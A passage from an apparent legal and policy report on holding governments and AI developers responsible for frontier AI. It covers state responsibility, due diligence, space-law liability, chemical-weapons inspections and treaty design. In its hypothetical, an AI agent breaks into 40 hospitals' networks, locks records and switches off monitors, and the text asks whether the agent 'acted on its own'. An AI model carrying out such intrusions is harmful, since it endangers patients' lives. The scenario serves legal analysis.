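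The SAFE AI Act's sponsors present it as a check on companies. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said when she announced it. Neither her office's summary nor Hashim and colleagues' account of the three bills mentions a government developer. Trahan has argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it, rather than in the national security apparatus. Her bill would give a civilian agency authority over OpenAI's models, but under the July text that authority would not have covered the NSA's models.

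### The rules for military and intelligence AI

Most of the published rules bind private firms, while American defence and intelligence programmes are subject mainly to policies that the executive branch wrote for itself. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar gap for national security. A treaty on government AI would have to build on the American policies or replace them.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in 2023, governs autonomous weapons. It requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber tools, so it would not cover a model that the Pentagon built to break into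 enemy networks.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that took the opposite approach. He wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, under contracts that allowed any lawful use. The contract demand led to the dispute with Anthropic. He also set up a board that can waive requirements set by the department's own policies, though not those set by statute. Internal policies therefore give little protection when the head of the department wants them waived.

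President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came with the most detailed public framework for how the intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI. The framework prohibited some uses, such as removing human control from a decision to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and testing for others. Agency officials could waive some of the safeguards, and a later president can withdraw the whole framework without asking Congress. The intelligence agencies' ethical principles from 2020 commit them to obeying the law, keeping people accountable and testing for bias, but give outsiders no way to enforce these commitments.

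The White House budget office issued rules in April 2025 for civilian agencies' use of AI. An agency must test AI before using it for high-impact decisions, such as who receives a public benefit, and must stop using a system that fails the minimum standards. The rules exclude national security systems.

All these documents deal mainly with how officials use AI, the last of the four decisions. None caps the size of a training run or requires an outside body to approve a new model. An army laboratory with enough money could train the most capable model in the world without breaking any of them, as long as it followed the rules on weapons and surveillance when it used the model.

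Some laws do bind these programmes. The Constitution and surveillance law limit spying on Americans whether an analyst or a model does the reading, and courts can enforce those limits if a case reaches them. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report regularly on autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2026 also required the department to form a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. Congress's strongest power is over money, since it could refuse to fund the AI Arsenal or attach conditions to the funding. But much of the relevant spending is classified, and only a few legislators and their staff can see what it buys.

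## When a state answers for what an AI developer does

Most of these laws and policies give a foreign government no claim if an American or Chinese AI system causes harm in its country. The law of state responsibility, an older part of international law that applies even without an AI treaty, might give it one. This law determines when one state must answer to another for breaking an international obligation. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make up for the injury, often by paying compensation.

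The main text on state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished in 2001. According to its commentary, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and that breaches one of its obligations under international law (International Law Commission, 2001). A failure to act can meet both conditions. Whether the state must also have meant harm or caused damage depends on the obligation.

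The articles are not a treaty. In 2025 governments discussed turning them into one but did not agree to do so, and they will return to the subject in 2028, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*. The United States opposes a treaty. In *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee*, its representative, Thornton (2025), called the articles useful but said that some go beyond customary law, without naming any. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, has treated the articles on state organs and on directed conduct as customary law, so the rules that matter most for AI developers are fairly secure.

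### Attribution

Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, armies, courts and local councils. Whatever an organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if the work is commercial. Under Article 7, the state is also responsible when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. Otherwise a government could escape many claims by saying nobody had authorised the act.

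Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have legal authority to do some of a government's work. The Commission's commentary, reprinted in a United Nations compilation, gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state answers for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets. Training and selling AI models is more like selling tickets. But if a statute let Bexley decide visa applications, those decisions would count as the state's. The private regulators that Dean Ball proposes might also qualify when they certify a developer, because they would hold a public licence to do a regulator's job.

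Article 8 covers private people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, and Mačák reads the article the same way for cyber operations. But the instructions, direction or control must concern the conduct that broke the law, so owning a company is not enough alone. When an Iranian state oil company in effect seized private property, a tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct the company to seize the property.

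### How much control is enough

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped them select targets. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the United States was responsible for everything the contras did, including the killing of prisoners and civilians. In 1986 the Court rejected this argument because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed these abuses. The Court still held the United States responsible for its own conduct, such as arming and training the rebels.

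In 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges required only that a state have "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, as well as pay for and equip it, but did not have to order each act.

In 2007, the ICJ rejected the looser "overall control" test for state responsibility in its judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The Court pointed out that the tribunal's job was to try individuals, and thought the test would make states responsible for too much. Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, replied that the Court had never shown what state practice supported its own "effective control" test. He thought that test was right for a lone individual, but that it let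 a state escape responsibility too easily when it worked through an organised group.

Cassese had been one of the Tadić judges, so he was defending his own decision, but his complaint about the Court's reasoning is fair. A victim state that sued at the ICJ would still have to meet the Court's test. Even the overall control test might not help it much, because the Tadić judges were dealing with armed groups rather than companies.

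### Due diligence

If a company's conduct is not attributable to its government, the victim state can still complain that the government itself failed to take reasonable steps against the harm. Three cases have shaped this duty of due diligence.

The first case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and forests across the American border. Canada and the United States agreed by treaty in 1935 to let arbitrators settle the dispute. In 1941 the arbitrators ruled that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. They held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter's emissions.

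In 1946, mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel badly damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ concluded in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines, because it kept a close watch on the channel, and that it had failed to warn the ships. The court did not determine who had laid the mines.

In Pulp Mills (2010), the ICJ ruled on mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to give the required notice before authorising them, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It explained that diligence means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them against public and private operators. When a project might seriously harm a neighbour's environment, the state must also make sure someone assesses the danger beforehand. The closest equivalent for AI would be compulsory testing before release.

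The duty arises when a state knows of the danger and has a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The mere presence of the danger on a state's territory does not prove that the state knew of it, but a government can't always excuse itself by not looking. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026) calls for the International Law Commission to examine more closely what a state "ought to have known", and argues that better technology raises that standard.

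This is a duty of conduct, which means a state must make its best efforts but does not guarantee that no harm will occur (Kenny, 2023). If Bexley's home country had sensible safety rules, enforced them and reacted quickly to warnings, it would meet the duty even if one of Bexley's models then caused deaths abroad. A duty to prevent all harm would make states automatically responsible for the conduct of private companies on their territory, which the attribution rules deliberately exclude.

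### Whether the duty reaches digital harm

Kenny argues that no general duty of due diligence exists. In his reading, the ICJ has always started from a more specific rule. It relied on the right of ships to pass peacefully through coastal waters in the Corfu Channel case, and on a river treaty and environmental law in Pulp Mills. He finds no equivalent rule for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not" knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but described this as a voluntary norm. Kenny thinks scholars who call the duty binding are trying to fill what they see as a dangerous gap in the law.

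Dias and Coco (2022), in *Cyber due diligence in international law*, take the opposite view on digital harm. They argue that a patchwork of existing protective duties already applies to digital technology, and they reject the idea of "cyberspace" as a separate place. A computer is always in some country, and that country's government can usually have it switched off.

Kenny is right about the voluntary norm, but his reading of the Corfu Channel judgment seems too narrow. One of the principles the Court listed behind Albania's duty was every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states, and the Court did not limit this to the sea. States remain divided over whether the obligation is binding in cyberspace. The Netherlands, for example, considers it binding, while Israel does not. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* also describes differences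 between European and Chinese views.

The International Law Commission took up the subject of due diligence in 2025, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, produced a first report in 2026. Ridings has asked whether the ICJ has allowed for a general duty not to harm other states or has kept due diligence as a standard attached to other duties. The Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the project as work in progress, so a government that suffered an AI attack now could not count on having that question answered in time.

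### A hospital attack by three kinds of developer

Suppose no AI treaty is in force, and an AI agent running on servers in Bexley's home country breaks into the networks of 40 hospitals in a neighbouring state. It locks patient records and switches off monitors, and people die.

The neighbour must first show where the agent came from, whoever built it. Tribunals require reasonable certainty about who acted, and an agent that routes its traffic through several countries would be harder to trace. The neighbour must also identify an obligation that the home state broke. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, notes that several governments, including the US government, judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its effects. Under that approach, deaths in 40 hospitals would make a strong case that the operation was a use of force.

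If a ministry's own laboratory ran the agent, attribution is simple because the laboratory is an organ of the state. The neighbour need not prove that a minister ordered the attack or knew of it. The home state's best defence might be that the agent acted on its own. The Commission's commentary requires some human act or omission behind every act of a state, and perhaps nobody at the laboratory chose the hospitals as targets. The neighbour could reply that officials chose to run the agent, connected it to the internet and did not test it properly. Marques argues that a state which deploys such a system answers for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen. That is sensible, but no international court has yet decided such a case.

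**A contractor following instructions.** If Bexley ran the agent for the government, the neighbour must prove what the instructions were and connect them to the damage at the hospitals. An order to attack the hospitals would be enough. The case is harder if the ministry told Bexley to disable an army network and the agent spread further. Under the commentary, the state answers for unlawful conduct that was incidental to the mission, but not for conduct that clearly went beyond it. If the army and the hospitals shared a network, the damage looks incidental. If the ministry had effective control of the operation, the state would answer even if Bexley ignored a particular instruction, such as one to avoid hospitals.

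The neighbour may never see the contract, which would probably be classified. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the place where the proof would be. A court might do the same in a case about a secret data centre, but it would still need convincing evidence.

If Bexley acted for itself, its conduct does not count as the state's, so the neighbour has to argue that the home state breached its duty of due diligence. It must first persuade the court that this duty applies to digital harm. Then it must prove that the home government knew, or perhaps should have known, of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps.

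The home state's responsibility could depend on timing. Suppose the neighbour gives the ministry the addresses of the servers at nine, and the ministry has the legal power to disconnect them by noon but waits two days. The home state would have a poor defence for the harm it could have prevented after noon, though not necessarily for harm in the first three hours. Its position would be worse if its leaders praised the attack and helped to continue it, because Article 11 makes a state responsible for private conduct that it adopts as its own.

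### Whether soft nationalization increases a government's exposure

Soft nationalization increases a state's responsibility for what an AI developer does, but mostly through the duty of due diligence. The more a government knows about a developer and the more power it has over the company, the harder it is for the government to claim that it could not have prevented the harm.

| What the government does | Is the hospital attack its own conduct? | Effect on due diligence |
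|---|---|---|
| Owns half of Bexley's shares | No, unless it used its votes to bring about the attack | May learn more, and could press the board to act |
| Tests the agent before release | Probably not | Can hardly deny knowing about dangers it found |
| Approves each customer | Probably not, unless it approved one in order to have the attack carried out | Could have refused a customer it knew to be dangerous |
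| Orders the operation | Yes | Matters little, since the state answers directly |

These answers apply existing rules to new facts, and a court might decide differently. They suggest that the United States would not be responsible for an attack by one of OpenAI's customers merely because officials had commented on the company's customer list. They also suggest that China's many ways of influencing its companies would not by themselves make it responsible for what those companies do. The ICJ held that money and general influence alone did not make the contras American agents.

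Bexley is a closer case under the emergency statute, because the government makes all four decisions. The ICJ accepts that a body can count as a state organ, whatever its legal form, if it depends completely on the state. If a company had that status, the government would be exposed to claims even over operations that no official ordered. The test is strict, though, and Bexley's lawyers could point to its shareholders and management.

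All this gives governments a reason not to look too closely, because an agency that never tests a model has no alarming results on file. The "ought to have known" standard would reduce that incentive if courts applied it firmly. *From Compute to Coercion* suggests that states could exercise diligence in practice by requiring cloud companies to identify customers, keep records and suspend dangerous uses. A government with such rules could show that it had taken reasonable steps without inspecting every model. The UN experts agreed in 2021 that their voluntary norm does not require states to monitor all digital activity on their territory.

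### The clause in space law

States can agree to answer for more than the general rules require, as they did for space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each party internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. This was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

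An AI treaty could copy the clause by making each party responsible for frontier AI development under its jurisdiction and requiring it to license and supervise developers. If the treaty also banned attacks on hospitals, the neighbour would have to prove only that Bexley's agent had carried out such an attack and that Bexley was under the home state's jurisdiction. It would not need evidence of secret instructions or of what officials knew. A government also could not avoid responsibility by leaving a dangerous project in formally private hands.

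Lawyers disagree about whether Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty treats private conduct as the state's own or only requires the state to make companies obey the treaty. The drafters of an AI version would have to choose. The second, lighter duty would resemble that of states that sponsor seabed mining, which must be diligent but are not responsible for every breach by a miner.

Responsibility for a breach also differs from liability for an accident. Under a separate 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would help the hospitals if the agent had attacked them by mistake.

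Governments may find these terms much harder to accept for AI than for rockets. Rocket launches are few and easy to see, but an AI company might be registered in one country, train its model in a second and serve customers from a third, and the treaty would have to specify which country was responsible. Published weights are a worse problem because few governments would agree to answer for every modified copy that a stranger runs abroad. The clause could cover only the original developer's training and release decisions, but then it would miss many of the people who might use the model to attack a hospital. Compulsory authorisation is also a licence, which Trump refused to create in his June order.

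### Getting a remedy

Even a state with a good claim may have nowhere to bring it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, whether by a general declaration, in a treaty or for the particular case. China has made no general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case. So unless a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction, the neighbour could not sue either country there without that country's consent.

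A state that wins its case may also struggle to enforce the judgment. After the 1986 judgment, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991. Britain won damages from Albania in 1949 but did not receive a settlement until the 1990s.

The neighbour could also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the responsible state comply. For example, it might suspend its duties under a trade agreement, as long as the response was proportionate. That could work between states of similar power, but a small country would hesitate to try it against the United States or China.

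The hospitals might sue the home state in their own country's courts, where they would face state immunity. Courts generally refuse to judge another state's governmental acts, though many allow claims over its commercial dealings and some over injuries it causes on local territory. The exception for local injuries may not cover a remote attack. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had used spyware on a man living in Maryland, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. Even if the hospitals won, they would find it hard to collect, since embassies, military equipment and other property in public use are usually protected from seizure.

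Bexley has no such immunity when it acts for itself, and may not gain any by working for a government. An American appeals court ruled in 2021 that serving foreign governments did not entitle NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, to a foreign state's immunity. The hospitals could therefore have a better chance of compensation from an independent firm than from a ministry laboratory, even though the laboratory's conduct is much easier to attribute to a state. They would still need to find Bexley's assets in their own country or persuade a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment.

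## Whether a treaty can reach private firms

A treaty could make governments control their developers in advance, which would be better than suing Bexley after its agent has shut down 40 hospitals. The best evidence that this can work comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. It bans chemical weapons and, because ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients, also provides for international inspections of private plants. Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) describes monitoring that reached further into the private sector than any earlier treaty had attempted.

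The Convention has 193 parties, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

### One duty, from the treaty to a factory

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Under its text, reproduced in *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each party must make sure that nobody on its territory makes or uses them for anything else, declare the relevant plants every year, and let inspectors in. Article VII covers how each party must pass these duties on. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) explains that a party needs laws with penalties, which must also cover its citizens abroad, and a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. All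 these duties fall on the state, and neither article places any directly on companies.

Suppose an American company makes ballpoint pen ink with thiodiglycol, a solvent also used to make mustard gas. The company has duties because Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998 and officials wrote detailed rules under it.

The first duty is to report. A plant must file a declaration if it produced, processed or consumed more than one metric ton of thiodiglycol in any of the last three calendar years. A plant that made 800 kilograms and consumed 300 would not have to file, because neither activity alone exceeds a ton. The ink company consumed 12 tons, so it files with BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The State Department, as the American National Authority, deals with the OPCW. Twelve tons also exceeds the inspection threshold, which BIS's *Initial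 and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* sets at ten tons.

When the OPCW picks a plant to inspect, the company gets about 48 hours' notice and has four hours to say whether it consents. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* lets the company refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it refuses, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if they show, among other things, that the plant has to report and that the OPCW followed its own procedures in choosing the plant.

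Commerce officials escort the inspectors throughout. The inspectors check that the plant is not making nerve agents and that its thiodiglycol was used to make ink. They may look at equipment, take photographs, interview staff, take samples, and read records going back to the start of the previous year. At the end, they review their written findings with the company and the officials.

The company would not want foreign inspectors to learn its recipe. Unless the Convention requires it, inspectors can't see data on research, prices, sales, patents or staff, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, but further protections called managed access then apply. According to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1997 law-firm advisory, the site may cover sensitive equipment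 and restrict where inspectors go, but must make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in some other way. The ink company might cover a control panel, for instance, and let inspectors test what comes out of the pipe. No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection, so these rules have had little use.

A firm can legally withhold consent, but it cannot obstruct an authorised inspection. eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* sets a civil penalty of up to $48,119 for each day of obstruction and $9,624 for each failure to report or keep records. A knowing violation can also bring a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance. The fines would not deter a large AI developer. With revenue of $30 billion a year, Bexley would earn $48,119 in about 51 seconds. An AI treaty that borrowed this system would need much larger fines, or would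 have to rely on court orders and the threat of prison.

### How much inspection this produces

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

| Type of plant | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents and similar chemicals, with few peaceful uses | 11 |
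| Schedule 2 | Ingredients of weapons with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | 10 |
| Other | Large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals | 130 |

It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March that travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

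OPCW inspectors do not visit most plants in a given year. In Britain, 66 organisations declared large-scale production of organic chemicals in 2025, and inspectors made three visits to such sites, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British officials collected information from about 350 organisations. National officials do most of the monitoring, and the OPCW checks a sample of it.

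The United States was slow to set this up. Its first declaration was due within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Implementation Act until October 1998, and the State Department did not publish its rules until the end of December 1999. Some developers release several generations of models in that time, so an AI treaty would work much better if parties had to pass their implementing laws before the treaty took effect.

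Congress also gave the president the power to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the Convention doesn't contain. If a president used this power to refuse an inspection that the Convention required, the refusal would be legal under US law but would still put the United States in breach, because a party can't use its domestic law as an excuse. If an AI treaty came with the same power, a president might well use it to refuse inspections of an AI company that worked closely with the NSA.

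### What the US Constitution requires

Without the 1998 Act, the Convention would probably have placed no enforceable duty on the ink company. The Supreme Court explained the general problem in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty required Texas to tell José Medellín, a Mexican citizen arrested for murder, that he could contact his consulate, but Texas did not tell him. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply.

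The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Texas did not have to comply with the ICJ's ruling. The ruling bound the United States under international law, but the treaties behind it were not "self-executing", meaning that American courts could not enforce them until Congress passed a statute. The president could not make them enforceable on his own. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

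American courts enforce some treaties without a statute, including a 1999 convention that makes airlines pay for passengers' injuries on international flights. But that convention specifies what the airline owes and to whom, and courts routinely award damages. An AI treaty that required each party to "ensure" safe training runs would be much closer to the promise in *Medellín*. Criminal penalties would need a statute in any case. An American president would therefore need two-thirds of the Senate to approve an ordinary treaty, and then majorities in both houses to pass a statute making it binding on companies.

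Congress would also have to word that statute carefully, as *Bond v. United States* (2014) showed. Carol Anne Bond had put toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with her husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons Act, but all nine justices sided with her. Six read the Act narrowly because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to make a local assault a federal chemical weapons crime. The other three thought the Act covered Bond's conduct but that Congress had no power to apply it to such conduct.

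*Bond* would probably not help a frontier developer much. A training run that costs billions of dollars, on chips from Taiwan, for customers in fifty countries, is plainly interstate and foreign commerce, which Congress can regulate with or without a treaty. The decision would matter more if a vague statute covered a student modifying an open model at home. A clear threshold for computing power would avoid most of that problem.

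The warrant requirement comes from the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if the owner objected, but could get one by showing that they had chosen the site under a reasonable general plan. Routine chemical inspections follow that model. For a challenge inspection without consent, the 1998 Act requires a criminal warrant, so officials must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Another country's suspicions might not meet that standard, especially if that country refused to share its intelligence.

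AI adds a practical problem because Amazon may own the data centre while Anthropic owns the training run. The chemical statute accepts consent from the owner, operator or occupant of the premises. An AI statute would need to specify whose consent counts, and whether a warrant for the data centre also covers a tenant's code and records.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI leaves parties much more freedom than the chemical one does. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. The convention's rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party need only "address" the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It declares whether it will do so by applying the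 convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change that choice later.

If Bexley's government chose the second option, it might publish some guidance and argue that this was enough. A neighbour that disagreed would have trouble proving a breach, because the convention sets no thresholds and has no inspectors.

The exemptions are wide too. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption would leave out most of the work of training a frontier model. Of the four decisions, the convention mainly covers who uses AI and for what.

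Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports criticism of the convention's private and military exceptions. It adds that the United States had signed but the Senate had not approved the convention by February 2025, and that China had stayed out. By mid-2025 the signatories also included the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, but none had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Its flexible terms probably made it easier to sign, but they also make it hard to tell from a signature what any company will have to do.

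### Firms that leave for a non-party

If only governments can join a treaty, a company that dislikes the treaty's duties can look for a government that has not joined. Deep-sea mining is the best current example. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the international seabed needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a state that has joined the convention. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to collect seabed lumps rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, explored the Pacific floor through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga.

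Nauru had worried that it might have to pay for damage it could not afford. In 2011, at the Authority's request, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion that a sponsoring state must do its best to make the company comply, including by passing and enforcing laws. The state also has some duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach. If it meets all these duties, it does not have to pay for harm the company causes. The chamber held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard, because companies would otherwise register in "sponsoring States of convenience", where the rules were weakest.

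That was a sensible answer to companies that shop around among parties, but it could do nothing about a state outside the system. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 American statute lets officials license seabed mining on their own. In March 2025, with the Authority's rules for commercial mining still unfinished, The Metals Company announced that it would seek an American permit instead. President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits in April, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, combined the application processes for exploration and mining. The company promptly filed a new application for a larger area, about 65,000 square kilometres, and that application was still awaiting a decision.

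After the switch, the company would still have to meet the conditions in American law. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* lists a maximum civil penalty of $93,058 for a violation of the 1980 statute. The company would also still depend on other countries. A Swiss firm supplies its mining ship, and the company has planned to process the metal in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are both parties to the Law of the Sea Convention, which forbids parties to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its system. An American permit would be worth much less if they refused to ship, process or buy the metal, but it is doubtful that they would risk that dispute with Washington.

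The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, made it expensive for countries to stay outside. Parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, and restrictions on products such as refrigerators followed. A non-party could be exempted from the bans if it proved it was keeping to the Protocol's limits. Because of the bans, a chemical company that moved to a non-party would have lost most of its foreign customers.

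Every country eventually joined. The trade rules removed the main commercial reason for staying out, but they were not the only cause. Poorer countries also got extra time and money, and the big producers were developing substitutes they could sell.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same method. It restricted trade with non-parties in Schedule 1 chemicals from the start and in Schedule 2 chemicals from April 2000, as NTI explains. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* (2010) turned the Schedule 2 restriction into a ban for American companies, so the ink maker could not sell thiodiglycol to Egypt, which has never signed the convention.

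Trade limits would work better on AI chips than on AI models. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. If both places joined the treaty, its parties could refuse to supply a developer that had moved to a non-party. They could also close their markets to its models, much as the EU can already do under the AI Act, but customs officers couldn't stop people from downloading them.

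The bigger difficulty is that the non-party might be the United States or China. Trade pressure works well on a small country, but these two each have enough customers, engineers and money to resist it, and China is building its own chip industry. If only one of them joined, developers could move to the other, and the treaty would mostly handicap the one that joined. If both joined, Bexley would need to find one of the very few countries with spare electricity, tens of thousands of advanced chips, and a government willing to defy both.

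### Binding firms directly

A company that can't join a treaty can still sign a contract with an organisation that the treaty creates. The Seabed Authority deals with miners this way. It can suspend or cancel a company's contract or impose a fine, and either side can take a dispute to an international chamber or to arbitration. An AI agency could make similar contracts if it had something that developers wanted, such as a guaranteed supply of chips. In return, the developers would accept inspections and limits on training.

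The case of The Metals Company shows two weaknesses in this plan. The Authority's contracts were with the subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored, while a separate American subsidiary applied in Washington. In July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. An AI contract should therefore bind the whole corporate group. The reward must also be something the company can't get elsewhere, or it will leave when another government offers better terms.

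Treaties can also make companies liable for damage. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled oil off England in 1967, governments agreed on a convention that makes shipowners liable for oil pollution, generally without proof of fault, and requires large tankers to carry insurance. National courts apply it. Each party must demand proof of insurance from every such tanker that uses its ports, even one registered in a country outside the convention, so an owner gains little by changing the ship's flag. Parties to an AI treaty could demand the same proof from anyone who sells a powerful model in their markets. This would reach Bexley wherever it trained its models, unless it gave the weights away.

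Alternatively, companies can sign a pledge of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu. They promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk was intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

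By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. That is a decent result for a promise without penalties, although eight signatories had apparently not published one, which was the easiest part of the promise. Compliance with the harder part looks weaker. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards, and replaced it with goals it called non-binding. The company argued that one firm's promises do not work when its competitors make no equivalent ones. Dropping the commitment is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. The delay in training its next model, which it announced in November, was voluntary.

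The promise to publish a framework has lasted better, partly because California and New York have written it into law. A pledge is a poor substitute for a law, but it can give legislators a useful starting point.

As Sofi complains, the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its tests of whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon. But the OPCW can't fine the ink company either; American officials do that under an American statute. AI lacks both a statute like that and an international body.

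### Where AI differs from chemicals

AI should be easier to inspect than the chemical industry in one respect, because perhaps a dozen companies train the most capable models, while chemical inspectors have thousands of plants to cover. Monthly visits to a dozen companies would total 144 a year, fewer than the OPCW makes now. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they would be hard to hide, though a developer could spread a training run over several smaller sites.

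The companies' interests are much less favourable. The ink maker does not want to sell mustard gas, so the ban means only some paperwork and an occasional inspection. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve the Convention. A limit on training would restrict the product in which AI companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars. Some might still accept a limit that bound their competitors equally, which is roughly what Anthropic said when it dropped its pledge. But they would have far more reason to cheat than a chemical company has.

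Managed access would also be harder to arrange at AI companies. Inspectors can confirm that a chemical plant makes ink without learning the recipe, and American law keeps research data out of their reach. But an AI company's research data may be the evidence they need. To find out how large a training run was, inspectors might need to see the logs, the code or the activity of the chips, which could reveal the methods a competitor would most like to copy. Software that reported only the total amount of computation would help, if both sides trusted it.

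The rules for AI would also go out of date sooner than those for chemicals. A molecule stays the same, and the OPCW has rarely changed its lists. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, new entries covering such agents did not come into force until June 2020. That delay was tolerable for chemicals, but a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become too high within two years if developers learned to get the same abilities from less computation. An AI treaty would therefore need a technical body with the power to change its thresholds quickly.

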